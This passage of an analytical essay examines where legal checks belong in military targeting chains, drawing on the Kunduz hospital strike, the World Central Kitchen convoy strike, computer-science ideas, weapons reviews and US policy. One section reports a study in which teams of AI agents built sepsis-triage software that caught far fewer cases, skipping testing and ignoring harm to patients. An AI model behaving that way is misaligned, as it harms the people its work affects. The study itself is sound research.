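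An expiry is imprecise. This one would have stopped the strike even if the road had stayed empty all day, and it would not have protected a family that broke the curfew and set out at 08:00.

A notice from the evacuation cell would be more precise. On Monday evening, the cell would enter the road, the start time and the likely number of people in a shared register of civilian movements. When planners created the record at 04:00, software would find that "road empty" conflicted with the register from 09:00 onward and hold the strike until they had dealt with the conflict. It would have to repeat the comparison whenever somebody added a movement, so that it also caught an evacuation agreed at 07:00. The cell would not need to know that a strike existed, so the force could keep most of its secrecy. Once the weapon is in the air, the hold has to reach it as a cancellation, which requires a working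 link. The record should therefore also have an expiry, which requires only a clock.

### Kunduz, October 2015

Early on 3 October 2015, a US AC-130U gunship fired for 30 minutes on a trauma hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) in Kunduz, Afghanistan. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) reported at least 30 dead and about 37 wounded. MSF (2016) later counted 42 dead, including 14 of its staff.

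The hospital had been on the US no-strike list for almost a year. MSF sent its coordinates to headquarters again on 29 September, the day after the Taliban took the city, and at least 35 people received them by email before the strike. But the approval process for operations did not require anyone to consult the list, and the plan for retaking the city passed a legal review without it.

The gunship's crew took off 69 minutes early to support US special forces under attack. They had no briefing and no chart of protected sites, and nobody had loaded the no-strike list for Kunduz into the aircraft's systems. An officer at the air headquarters emailed updated material that showed the hospital, but the aircraft's data link failed before the crew received it. The headquarters did not confirm that the email had arrived or try to pass the information by radio or through another aircraft.

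The intended target was an Afghan intelligence service compound that insurgents had seized. Afghan troops planned to clear it that night, and an air controller with the US ground force radioed its coordinates to the crew. The coordinates were right, but the aircraft had moved away from the city to avoid a threat from the ground. This made its sensors less accurate, and the camera pointed at a field. The crew searched nearby and found a large compound about 300 metres away, which was in fact the hospital, and entered it in the fire-control system as the target.

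The crew then had a good chance to discover the error. When the aircraft moved back over the city, a sensor operator entered the original coordinates again, and this time the camera settled on the correct compound. The operator told the others and asked for confirmation before they declared anyone hostile. But the navigator told the controller only that the coordinates had led to a field. Neither the controller nor the ground commander could see either compound, so they relied on an Afghan description of an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate. The hospital more or less matched it. The crew asked whether they should hit the T-shaped building, and the controller said yes.

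Less than a minute before firing, the crew radioed the target's coordinates to headquarters. They used the wrong radio procedure, and nobody acknowledged the message. The first rounds hit at 02:08, and MSF staff began phoning for help at about 02:19. An officer asked for and got the crew's coordinates, then asked whether their fire was affecting the trauma centre "to the south". The crew replied that all the effects were in and around the T-shaped building, without realising it was the trauma centre. Staff matched the coordinates to the hospital at about 02:33, and the firing stopped around 02:38.

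Comparing the aim point with the no-strike list could have prevented the strike, but the list was at headquarters and the aim point was in the aircraft. The email should have given the crew the list, and the radio call should have given headquarters the aim point in time for somebody to look it up, but neither did. CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* notes that the crew lacked "ready access" to the database.

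According to CENTCOM (2016), the military responded by loading the no-strike database onto aircraft before take-off, so that crews now depend less on communications after launch. Even a month-old copy would have included the Kunduz hospital, but the crew or their software would still have had to compare it with the aim point.

An authorisation record could also have caught the error, because the crew moved the target 300 metres without new approval. Crews sometimes have to correct bad coordinates, so the software should let them, but it should treat the new location as a new target that needs its own no-strike search and approval.

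### World Central Kitchen, April 2024

On the night of 1 April 2024, Israeli forces struck three cars carrying staff of the food charity World Central Kitchen (WCK) in Gaza and killed seven people. The Australian Government's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024) gives a detailed account. Air Chief Marshal Mark Binskin, who wrote the report, could not compel evidence, but he met the Israeli investigators and watched the unedited drone video.

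WCK had agreed the trip with an Israeli liaison office, which received a list of the vehicles, photographs of the people and a planned route. The army's main order for the delivery focused on the jetty where the food would come ashore. The convoy's movements were in an annex, which Southern Command sent out separately some hours later. Israeli investigators found that the details did not reach the brigade watching the convoy or the brigade's drone operators. Binskin leaves open the possibility that some people received the documents but did not read them fully.

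During the journey, a local guard on one of the aid trucks fired into the air. Brigade officers took this for a Hamas hijacking and contacted the liaison office, which could not reach the convoy. The office eventually reached WCK's headquarters in the United States, which sent a WhatsApp message to a worker in Gaza. These exchanges apparently continued after the cars were hit.

At a warehouse, the brigade asked to attack the escort vehicles. Higher command refused because the vehicles were too close to the aid trucks, and the division commander barred further strikes around humanitarian convoys that night. The guards then drove north, while the WCK staff left in their own three cars. A drone operator mistakenly thought that one of the WCK drivers had put a gun in a car. Brigade staff decided that the situation had changed now that the cars had left the warehouse, and that they could attack.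 The drone operators could not see the WCK logos on the roofs in the dark. The three strikes came about two minutes apart, and survivors of each of the first two strikes moved to the next car.

The main missing link was between Southern Command, which had the movement plan, and the people who decided what the drone video showed. The plan alone might not have saved the workers, because it did not mention armed guards and the brigade might still have suspected a hijacking. But it listed the charity's vehicles, and Binskin thinks people who knew the plan saw the same events "through a different lens". He also thinks a live line to the aid workers would probably have cleared up the confusion.

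The division commander's direction reached the brigade's chief of staff, but its wording was ambiguous. "Around humanitarian convoys" could mean the trucks, the escort cars or the area near the warehouse. A hold in an authorisation record would have identified the three cars, lasted until morning and named the division commander as the only person who could lift it. Brigade staff would then have had to ask whether the situation had changed instead of deciding for themselves.

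The case also suggests that permission to strike should expire by default, while protection should stay with a vehicle until someone with the authority to remove it does so. After leaving the warehouse, the WCK cars were late, so they abandoned their planned return route and headed straight for their accommodation. The change of route made no difference that night because the brigade had already decided to strike, but a protection tied to the planned route would have lapsed when the cars left it.

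### What computer science can lend

In 1984 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark addressed a related problem with the end-to-end argument, which holds that some functions can be completed only at the endpoints of a system. Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. The network can check every packet at every hop, but a faulty disk or memory chip may still damage the file before it enters the network or after it leaves. The only way to confirm that the transfer worked is to compare the finished copy with the original. Checks along the way still save time by catching errors early.

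The Kunduz strike fits this argument closely. Several people confirmed what others had told them, but only comparing the approved coordinates with the actual aim point could show that the two differed. The argument is less helpful for proportionality, because a missile does not receive all the information needed to judge it, whereas the receiving computer in a file transfer has everything it needs to check the file. A damaged file can also be sent again, but a strike on the wrong building is permanent, so early checks in a kill chain do more than save time.

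In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a reference monitor, a component that every request by a program to read or change data has to pass through. Nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough to test completely. In a kill chain, the obvious place for one is the final release of the weapon. It could confirm that a signed record exists, that the aim point is inside the permitted area, that the impact will come before the expiry and that no cancellation has arrived. These are simple comparisons. Judging whether civilian harm is excessive would make the monitor too complicated to test that thoroughly.

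Older guns and rockets have nowhere to install a monitor, and troops under attack must be able to shoot back without waiting for a record. The self-defence exception is easy to abuse or misapply. The Kunduz crew asked which rule of engagement applied, and the controller answered self-defence. The ground commander believed an Afghan convoy was under fire, but it was not, and it was still about 9 kilometres from its objective. A monitor that accepted the word "self-defence" alone would have allowed the attack, but one that also required the position of the troops in danger could have compared it with the convoy's tracker.

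The third idea, the gap between time of check and time of use, concerns facts that change after approval. For example, in software, a program confirms that a user may edit a file, but an attacker swaps the file for another before the program writes to it. The check was correct, but the program changes the wrong file. Programmers usually prevent this by locking the file or by combining the check and the change in a single step that nothing can interrupt. At the depot, the gap lasted from 04:00 to 09:20. A commander cannot lock a public road, so the best available remedy is to shorten the gap and recheck the facts that change fastest, though even a camera on the weapon leaves a gap of a few seconds.

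This idea is more useful for the WCK strikes than for Kunduz, where it explains little because the hospital's status had not changed for a year. Israeli investigators found that the brigade broke its own procedures by not identifying the targets again before it hit the second and third cars. Binskin attributes six of the seven deaths to that breach. The brigade relied on one check for all three strikes, and by the second strike the targeted car also held survivors from the first. An authorisation record should therefore state how many attacks it covers, and each further attack should require a new check.

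### Hold fire or carry on

A weapon or crew that loses its link cannot receive a cancellation, so the designer has to decide in advance whether it should hold fire or continue under the last valid limits.

If drones hold fire when they lose their link, the enemy can easily defend itself by jamming them. Suppose a force sends 20 drones against rocket launchers, and jamming cuts the link to 12 of them. If those 12 hold fire, only eight attack, and the launchers may fire on a town in the meantime. To get 20 attacks with the same share of drones jammed, the force would have to send 50.

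A weapon that continues after losing its link can still carry out the attack, but the force can no longer stop it if its own troops enter the area, the target leaves or a ceasefire begins. The authorisation's expiry time limits how long this danger lasts. If headquarters renews a ten-minute authorisation just before the link fails and cancels the strike a minute later, the weapon can still act on the cancelled approval for another nine minutes. A two-minute authorisation would cut that to one minute, but any interruption longer than two minutes would then stop the weapon.

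*Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives" to keep commanders morally and legally responsible for autonomous weapons. It argues that a device remains under command if an identifiable person directs its activities and is accountable for its behaviour. This supports letting a device continue within limits that a commander has set for the situation. But those limits can be out of date even when it is clear who is responsible, and the families on the depot road would have been in the same danger whoever had signed the limits.

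Whether a weapon should continue or hold fire depends on which assumptions could fail before impact. A weapon approaching a warship on an empty sea can reasonably continue for some time, but one approaching a yard beside a public road should hold fire unless it can check the road itself. A sensible default would be to continue only if every assumption in the record is likely to stay true until impact.

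Crews often lose only part of their communications. At Kunduz the data link had failed, but the crew could still talk to headquarters by radio. They had watched the hospital for 68 minutes, so reading out the coordinates and waiting for a reply would have added little delay. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan recommended that commands prepare primary, alternate, contingency and emergency means of communication. For a no-strike search, the procedure should also treat silence as a refusal, because the crew at Kunduz fired after their last message went unanswered.

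### Secrets and allies

Some fields in an authorisation record could expose an informant or reveal that a force can read the enemy's messages. Headquarters can replace these fields with a date, a reliability grade and a reference number that a cleared officer can look up. This protects the source, but the next unit has to take the grade on trust. An enemy who captures a drone could also read the remaining fields, which is a reason to load each drone with only the limits for its own mission.

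If the evacuation cell received a message each time its entry in the civilian-movement register stopped a strike, it could work out where the force planned to attack. The software should therefore acknowledge every entry in the same way, whether or not the entry conflicts with a planned strike. The register also needs protection because it lists where large groups of civilians will be.

When allies work together, they may interpret a record differently or lack access to the information behind it. The record should state which country's standard of certainty the approving officer applied. One country may forbid a type of attack that another permits, and each may bar the other from searching its databases. On the night of the Kunduz strike, a US special operations headquarters thought that the Afghan force was heading for a prison in the south of the city and had a drone watching it. The US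 ground force had the coordinates of the real objective. With a shared record of the Afghan plan, the headquarters would at least have seen that it was watching the wrong place.

### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a general system for carrying legal authority between machines. AULA is designed mainly for AI agents that do business across organisations, though the paper has a short section on defence. An independent register ties each AI system to an identified legal person, such as a company or a defence ministry. The AI system's rules are written both in ordinary language and as code. Before each act, a component called the legal interlock applies the code and allows the act, denies it or refers it to a human.

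The system's authority travels in a signed "legal envelope", much like an authorisation record. If the link fails, the interlock continues to apply the last version it received, but only within limits set in advance. In a fictional example, a search-and-rescue drone flies through mountains where it will probably lose contact. An onboard chip checks every manoeuvre against the mission plan. If headquarters cancels the mission, the drone stops when the link returns or its authority runs out, whichever comes first.

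AULA therefore uses the second option for lost links, with an expiry as a backup. Unlike a simple record, it also prevents a system from passing on more authority than it has. Cancelling the original authority cancels everything derived from it, although a machine that is out of contact may keep using its authority until that authority expires.

For some classes of attack, AULA can require separate approval from a commander and a legal officer before the weapon may act. This would let the legal officer stop a strike. The requirement would work poorly for a target that appears after the link has failed, unless both officers had approved that kind of attack beforehand.

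In a coalition, each country would keep its own register, and a shared agreement would record what each forbids. But the system normally compares the two sides' versions of the rules only after an act. If one ally's weapon were using last week's restrictions, the mismatch might be discovered only after the strike. Requiring approval from both countries' interlocks would avoid this but add delay.

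Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal leaves anything the rules omit unconstrained, and it cannot supply a fact that nobody thought to ask for. At the depot, AULA could have enforced the 08:30 expiry, but it would have found the evacuees only if somebody had written a rule requiring a search of planned civilian movements. It can reject altered data, but an outdated entry with a valid signature would pass. It also cannot make an officer read a request before approving it, though it would record who approved it.

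Blycha and colleagues leave judgments of distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer. They plan a separate paper on lethal autonomous weapons, and they have not yet fully described how an attacker might defeat the system. Simulations comparing AI agents with and without AULA are running on a supercomputer, but the results are not yet out. For now, Kunduz and the invented depot example provide the best reason to use expiry times and locked coordinates, and a force could adopt both without building the rest of the architecture.

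## Choosing how many checks to have and where

Expiry times and locked coordinates enforce an approval already given. A force still has to decide how many times to check a strike's legality, and where in the kill chain. Each added check holds up lawful strikes as well as unlawful ones, and a second check based on the same file as the first will repeat many of its mistakes.

### Four arrangements

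A force could rely on a single check at headquarters, so that no strike goes ahead without a legal decision there. It could rely on a single check at the weapon, which would block any attack that failed its onboard tests. It could give every component its own check. Or it could keep those local checks and add a whole-operation review by people who can see the linked parts together.

| Arrangement | What it sees | Latest point it can act | Speed | Resistance to tampering | Who can override it |
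|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gate at headquarters | The commander's plan and other strikes, but mostly second-hand facts | Release, or later if a cancellation can reach the weapon | Minutes to days, with queues | Well guarded, but one false record can affect every strike | Usually the commander who wants the strike |
| One gate at the weapon | The aim point and its surroundings now, but little of the plan | Seconds before impact | Almost no delay | Weak, because an enemy can jam, deceive or capture it | The crew or whoever loads its settings; after launch, perhaps nobody |
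| A check at every component | Each component's own facts, but not the combination | Several points, up to seconds before impact | Slow if the checks run one after another | An intruder must defeat several checks, unless they share a database | A different person at each component |
| Local checks plus a whole-operation review | The same facts, plus how strikes and civilian movements affect each other | Before release for the review, up to impact for local checks | Slower for linked strikes, little change for others | As above, but the review is an attractive target | A commander senior to all the planning teams |

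The cases already described show fairly well how the four placements differ. Shortly before firing on the hospital in Kunduz, the crew radioed the hospital's coordinates to headquarters, which had the no-strike list. A gate at headquarters could have saved the hospital if the crew had needed an answer before firing. A gate at the weapon could also have saved it if the list had been on board. But a gate at the weapon would probably have allowed the strike on the school in Minab, since the missile apparently hit the building that planners had chosen. Checks at every component might have stopped both strikes, but they did not stop the hypothetical strike on the fuel depot, where each component's facts were correct and only the combination was unlawful.

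Only the fourth arrangement is designed for that last kind of error, but not every force needs it. A warship under missile attack on the open sea has seconds to respond and few civilians nearby, so limits programmed into the gun are probably enough. A small headquarters that plans three strikes a week in one room already reviews the whole operation in its planning meetings. The case for a separate review is strongest in a kill web, where several teams plan quickly and do not see one another's work.

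### What extra checks buy

Suppose a hypothetical headquarters receives 1,000 target nominations a day, 20 of them unlawful. One check catches 90 per cent of the unlawful nominations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the lawful ones, so each day it misses 20 × 0.1 = 2 unlawful nominations and raises 980 × 0.05 = 49 false flags.

If three such checks run in a row and their errors are independent, an unlawful target gets through only when all three miss it. The expected number is 20 × 0.1³ = 0.02 a day, or one every 50 days. But a lawful target avoids a flag only if all three pass it, so the checks wrongly flag 980 × (1 − 0.95³), or about 140, a day. If each false flag takes 30 minutes to resolve, that is about 70 staff hours a day.

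The 0.02 figure holds only if the three checks fail independently. Suppose 8 of the 20 unlawful nominations come from one wrong database record that all three checks read. All three will pass those 8, however carefully each is done.

| Checks | Unlawful targets missed per day | Lawful targets flagged | Staff hours on false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, reading the wrong record | 9.2 | 49 | 24.5 |
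| Three, all reading the wrong record | About 8 | About 140 | 70 |
| One, with its own evidence | 2 | 49 | 24.5 |
| Two, one reading the record and one with its own evidence | 0.9 | About 96 | 48 |

The second and third checks that read the bad record take about 45 hours a day and together catch roughly one more unlawful target. A single check with its own evidence does much better than all three and takes about a third of the work. If the force has the capacity for a second check, it should pair one that reads the record with one that does not.

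A check could get its own evidence from a new satellite image, a public map or a call to somebody who knows the town. Völkerrechtsblog points out that journalists identified the Minab school as civilian from open sources alone, and concludes that the military could feasibly have done the same. If so, a force that skips such verification may be falling short of its duty to do everything feasible. Checks can easily lose their independence, though. For example, two AI models from different companies are not independent if both read the same target folder.

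The table also assumes that whoever resolves a flag always gets it right. With one independent check, 18 of the 67 flags are correct. With three, about 20 of 160 are, so staff find that seven in every eight holds were needless. Automation bias leads people to miss problems that software did not flag, and so many false alarms could teach them to dismiss correct flags too. If tired reviewers wrongly clear one in ten of the unlawful targets that reach them, about 2 a day get through, a hundred times the figure predicted for three checks.

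### What counts as one attack

Someone must decide where an attack begins and ends before weighing its civilian harm against its military advantage. On ratifying Additional Protocol I, ten states made almost identical declarations that the advantage is that of the attack as a whole, according to Chatham House's *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (2018). They were Australia, Canada, New Zealand and seven western European countries, including Britain. Germany's version, in Verdragenbank's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a Dutch government treaty record, refers to the advantage from "the attack considered as a whole". The United States and Israel, which are not parties to the Protocol, have said much the same.

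Chatham House proposes treating a strike as a whole attack only if its expected advantage does not depend on any other act. If other acts contribute to the advantage, the attack is the whole operation. Destroying one anti-aircraft site may achieve little unless the force also destroys the others nearby, so those strikes count as one attack. In 1944 the Allies bombed bridges, fuel dumps and airfields around the Pas de Calais mainly to make Germany expect a landing there. Anyone judging those raids without knowing about the planned landing in Normandy would have seen almost no reason for them.

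A commander must assess the advantage and the harm over the same set of strikes. For example, a commander who counts the advantage gained from six strikes must also count the deaths from all six.

There is also an upper limit, though lawyers disagree about where it lies. One scholar has argued that the frame is the whole military campaign. The experts at an ICRC meeting on proportionality thought the attack had to remain a finite operation with defined limits. Some of them warned against counting victory itself as the advantage, since victory would seem to outweigh any number of deaths. At the other extreme, prosecutors in the *Galić* case wanted the judges to assess each shelling and sniping incident separately, and the judges did so for at least one, the shelling of a football tournament.

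These definitions affect where a check can work. The United States told the UN talks in 2019 that a single firing of a weapon "might only be one part of an 'attack'", as Boulanin and colleagues report. If that is right, a check on each weapon may cover only part of an attack. The ICRC report also relays the argument that nobody in a coordinated operation can judge proportionality from their own part of it, and the experts thought a higher commander might sometimes be better placed to assess the strategic advantage. Junior officers are still responsible, since most delegations that negotiated the treaty wanted the precautions to cover close combat, where a junior commander may have to make very serious decisions about civilians.

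A reviewer should not simply add up the harm from a month of unrelated strikes. Chatham House finds little support for the view, suggested by a UN tribunal in the *Kupreškić* case, that repeated attacks in a legal grey area might be unlawful because of their cumulative harm. It thinks that repeated heavy harm raises the separate question of whether the attacker is taking the required precautions. In a whole-operation review, the reviewer could reasonably ask that question even where each strike looked proportionate.

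### Two bridges, two planning teams

In another invented case, an enemy ammunition convoy can cross a river by a north bridge or a south bridge. One team plans to destroy the north bridge at 14:00 and expects 4 civilian deaths. A second team, at a different headquarters, plans to destroy the south bridge at 14:20 and expects 5. Destroying only one bridge would force the convoy to take a 20-minute detour, but destroying both would stop it for two days.

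A team that looks only at its own bridge may reject a lawful operation, because 4 or 5 deaths seem too many for a 20-minute delay. A team that knows the larger aim may make the opposite mistake and weigh the whole two-day delay against only the deaths at its own bridge. Under the dependence test, the two strikes are one attack, so the correct comparison is between a two-day delay and 9 deaths.

The timing of the strikes also matters, because traffic will move to the south bridge once the north bridge falls. If that triples the number of people there by 14:20, the second strike will kill about 15, raising the total deaths from 9 to 19. Both teams' estimates were correct for ordinary traffic. A reviewer with both plans could have the teams strike at the same moment, which would bring the estimate back to 9.

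The reviewer would also have to make each approval depend on the other. If a bus broke down on the south bridge and the second team cancelled, the first strike would kill 4 people for a 20-minute delay, so a hold on either strike has to stop both. Each strike's authorisation record could list the other strike as an assumption.

Checking strikes against one another takes time. A thousand strikes form 499,500 possible pairs, too many for people to compare by hand. Software would have to pick out strikes that overlap in place or time, rely on the same military advantage or affect the same civilians. If it found 60 such groups a day and reviewers spent half an hour on each, the review would take 30 staff hours a day. The software would miss any connection it was not programmed to find, such as a power station that supplies a distant hospital. If a launcher will be gone in two minutes, there is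 no time for a joint review before the strike. The force would have to rely on local checks for that strike, then hold the review before attacking anything else nearby.

The review also gathers secrets in one place, so anyone who broke into it could learn where the force would strike next and where civilians would be moving. Reviewers could do most of their work with locations, times, danger areas and expected advantage, and leave the names of informants with the unit that recruited them. Allies may refuse to share even that much, and the review would then cover only part of the operation and should be labelled as partial. Britain's plan to minimise central coordination of its Digital Targeting Web would make such a review harder to build.

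Finally, a central review is a single point of failure. A missile or a power cut could halt every linked strike. A software fault that approved everything would be worse, because staff might not notice it for days. A second site running the same software would help with the missile but not with the fault. When the review is unavailable, a sensible default is to hold linked strikes and let the others continue under local checks. The force would still have to keep those local checks rigorous, since the staff who run them may become less careful once they know someone else will check later.

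### When everyone is partly responsible

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of each member of a group to do less because others could act. Boulanin and colleagues report that critics of sharing legal responsibility along the chain of command raise this objection, arguing that no one is fully responsible when everyone is partly responsible. Kunduz fits this pattern well, since at least 35 people had received the hospital's coordinates by email.

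*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect among AI agents. In the main test, agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95 per cent of cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose between them. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager split the work among eight coders who could not message one another. They ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models from Anthropic.

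With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the lone agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice the harm, or try to fix it when they noticed it.

The researchers then tried naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. This raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 points over the ordinary team, slightly more than the 24-point advantage of a lone agent. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points. The effect of the lead alone varied widely by model, from 79 points with Mythos Preview to nothing with the oldest model.

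Several remedies that resemble a check at every component did not reliably close the gap. These included having coders review one another's work, even when told to look for safety problems, and telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety.

Results on the other tasks were weaker. In a second software task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. A safety lead alone improved the safety score by only 1.5 points, which could have been chance, and a lead plus a written specification improved it by 8.5, against 12.4 for a lone agent. Srinivasan and colleagues also had teams write consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom wanted help with things like evading sanctions. These teams had an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation. The Claude Opus 4.1 teams scored higher on ethics than a lone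 agent, though another Claude model did the marking and most of the other models had smaller gaps to close.

In the sepsis study, the researchers estimated that testing, noticing and fixing account for 84 per cent of the gap between teams and lone agents. They observed those behaviours but did not assign them, so the estimate does not prove that the behaviours caused that share of the gap. They also tested only one company's models.

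The study bears most directly on a headquarters that uses a team of AI agents to build a target folder or a strike plan. Such a team could divide the work in the same way, with each agent completing its own part correctly and none examining the result. The evidence is much weaker for human staff, who have ranks, training and the possibility of a court martial. The sepsis agents could also test their program against labelled patient records and see exactly how many cases it missed, which a targeting team cannot do before a strike. A higher catch rate in the sepsis task also partly reflects a choice to treat more people at greater cost, much as a targeting safety lead might stop more unlawful strikes by stopping more strikes overall.

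The combination of a view of the whole and the power to change any part carries over best. A reviewing officer who could not stop a strike would have only the view. Britain's declarations, in Verdragenbank's text, limit the treaty duty to call off an attack to people with "the authority and practical possibility" to do so. On that reading, a reviewer without the power to stop a strike would have no legal duty to cancel it.

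### A main and a backup place for each question

Even if an operation names one reviewer, different legal questions may need to be answered at different places. Sari splits verification into four parts, while Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, splits AI-supported targeting into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. A legal adviser could settle legal qualification for a whole category of targets, but someone has to repeat identification or location for each strike.

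The allocation below assigns each question to the place with the best facts and enough time to use them. It assigns the backup check to a place with different facts, for the reason shown in the earlier arithmetic.

| Legal question | Main place | Backup | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is there? | Sensor | Nomination tool, using a second source | The sensor crew can measure its own error; another source may show what the crew missed |
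| How reliable is the information? | Nomination tool | Headquarters, by ordering a new look | Analysts can compare sources without a weapon in the air |
| Is it a military objective with no special protection? | Headquarters, at target validation | A no-strike and public-map search at release | Validation needs legal judgment; the search can catch an outdated folder |
| Is this the same object? | Weapon or crew | Headquarters, by comparing the reported aim point with the approved one | The crew has the current view; headquarters has the approved coordinates |
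| Would another weapon, time or target endanger fewer civilians? | Command-and-control system | Whole-operation review | Planners know their own options; reviewers also know those of other teams |
| Can the attacker warn civilians? | Command-and-control system | Whole-operation review | A warning about one strike could send people towards another |
| Would the civilian harm be excessive? | Commander, or the whole-operation review for linked strikes | Weapon or crew, which can stop if people appear | Weighing needs the plan; a late view can show that the estimate is wrong |
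| Should the attack stop? | Weapon or crew, while they can still act | Headquarters, by sending a cancellation | The crew can act fastest; headquarters may learn things that the crew cannot see |

The table has no row for AI models because they can assist in most of these places but are not the best place to answer any of the questions.

Forces probably get the reliability row wrong most often. If a headquarters asks the same analyst to reread the same folder, it has no independent backup. The row on excessive harm is the hardest to back up. A drone crew can discover that 120 people are standing beside a fuel depot, but it cannot work out whether delaying an enemy unit by one day is worth their lives. The crew's backup role is therefore to stop and ask, and not to strike the depot if nobody answers in time.

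## Testing the linked system and tracing fault after a wrongful strike

After a force decides where each legality check belongs, it still has to test whether the checks work when the components are connected. International law requires states to review new weapons before using them, but that review works much better for a missile than for a network.

### The weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers can reject the item or attach conditions. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) imagines an armed robotic vehicle that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately when it drives slowly over firm ground in good weather, but does much worse at speed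 in the rain. A reviewer could give commanders a checklist that limits the vehicle to the first set of conditions.

Few states appear to do this. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to review weapons. The United States reviews them as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 is customary law.

The treaty requires states to review weapons, means of warfare and methods of warfare, but it doesn't define these terms, which determine the scope of the review. A weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks, and most states include its integral parts, such as a missile's targeting sensor. A means of warfare is other equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack. A method is a general way of using either, such as high-altitude bombing or attacks by drone swarms.

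Reviewing each component separately works badly in a kill web. Even a very careful review of the missile that struck the school in Minab would probably have shown that it was accurate, because the error was in a database. In the invented fuel depot case, every component could have passed its own review.

A new combination of existing systems may also escape review because nobody has bought anything. Buchan treats an existing item as "new" when somebody changes it materially. Software that defends a state's own network needs another review if engineers modify it to attack an enemy's, but a drone that has only become lighter does not. Connecting a surveillance camera to a missile battery therefore probably calls for a review, since the camera now helps to aim weapons. The Pentagon's replacement of Claude in Maven is a harder case. The software's purpose stayed the same, but a different model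 can make different mistakes, so a cautious reviewer would re-examine any targeting task the new model performs.

### Whether to review software that only advises

Klonowska (2020), in *Article 36*, argues that states should review AI decision-support systems because these can play a critical role in a long chain of human and machine decisions without firing anything. In a shorter version on an ICRC blog (2022), she says that new technology has already widened the meaning of Article 36. States once reviewed only objects that directly influenced the battlefield, but including cyber capabilities opened the way to reviewing systems that cause harm through a chain of effects, though not those used for purely passive spying.

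Buchan similarly classes Lavender and the Gospel as means of warfare because they help people find targets, even though a person makes the final decision. He would exempt software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate.

The opposing case starts with the wording, which covers weapons, means and methods but does not mention advice. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems. Sari likewise treats autonomous weapons as subject to the law on weapons because they apply force themselves, unlike software that only advises. The practical objection is that weather forecasts, maps and messaging software all contribute to strikes, and a state that tried to review everything might do the reviews poorly. Buchan's exemption for terrain maps would be hard to apply if planners used the same map to choose an aim point.

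The practical objection justifies sorting software by what it does, but not exempting all of it. A tool that ranks people for attack probably influences who dies more than many of the missile parts that states already review. A review could also produce useful conditions. For a nomination tool, the reviewer might require a hold on every record older than a set limit. However, no advance review can establish that a particular strike will be proportionate, and Buchan accepts that commanders usually have to make such judgments in context.

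### American and Australian rules

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes the original 2012 version. Under it, designers must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate the weapon. The hardware and software must go through rigorous verification and realistic testing. If a weapon can't complete an attack as its operator intended, it should prompt for further input or stop.

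The 2023 version of the directive is still about weapons. Sari quotes its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, one meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Suppose software proposes a building, an officer confirms it within seconds and a missile hits it. The missile is semi-autonomous and the software is not a weapon, so the senior-level review that the directive requires for many autonomous weapons applies to neither.

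Australia's 2024 guide, which Buchan quotes, extends legal review of autonomous weapons from first concept to service in the field. Reviewers may approve a weapon subject to "employment considerations". Buchan thinks Article 36 requires less, because only a material change makes a weapon new. The Australian approach fits a kill web better, since a kill web's databases, models and connections keep changing. But the guide's commitment to lifelong review is for autonomous weapons and might not cover a nomination tool.

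The American rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump told the Pentagon to remove unnecessary barriers to deploying AI quickly and to update the directive within 90 days, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December.

Within a week of the president's order, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would also require records of the data and logic behind target selection and a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to confirm that systems work in realistic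 conditions against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that the committee voted 18 to 9 to send the bill to the full Senate, and that Senator Mark Kelly's provision would effectively override a looser directive if it became law. Several other Democrats introduced separate bills. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would ban the use of AI to target nuclear weapons, whereas the committee's text bars AI only from the decision to launch or detonate one.

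The near-miss repository could be the most useful of these proposals for a kill web. A unit that catches a wrong coordinate at the last moment may treat it as a minor local problem, but someone who sees 40 such reports from different units can notice that the wrong coordinates all came from the same database.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a kill web has 20 sensors, 5 nomination tools, 4 headquarters and 12 weapons, and every component can work with every component in the next group. Commanders can then form 20 × 5 × 4 × 12 = 4,800 chains.

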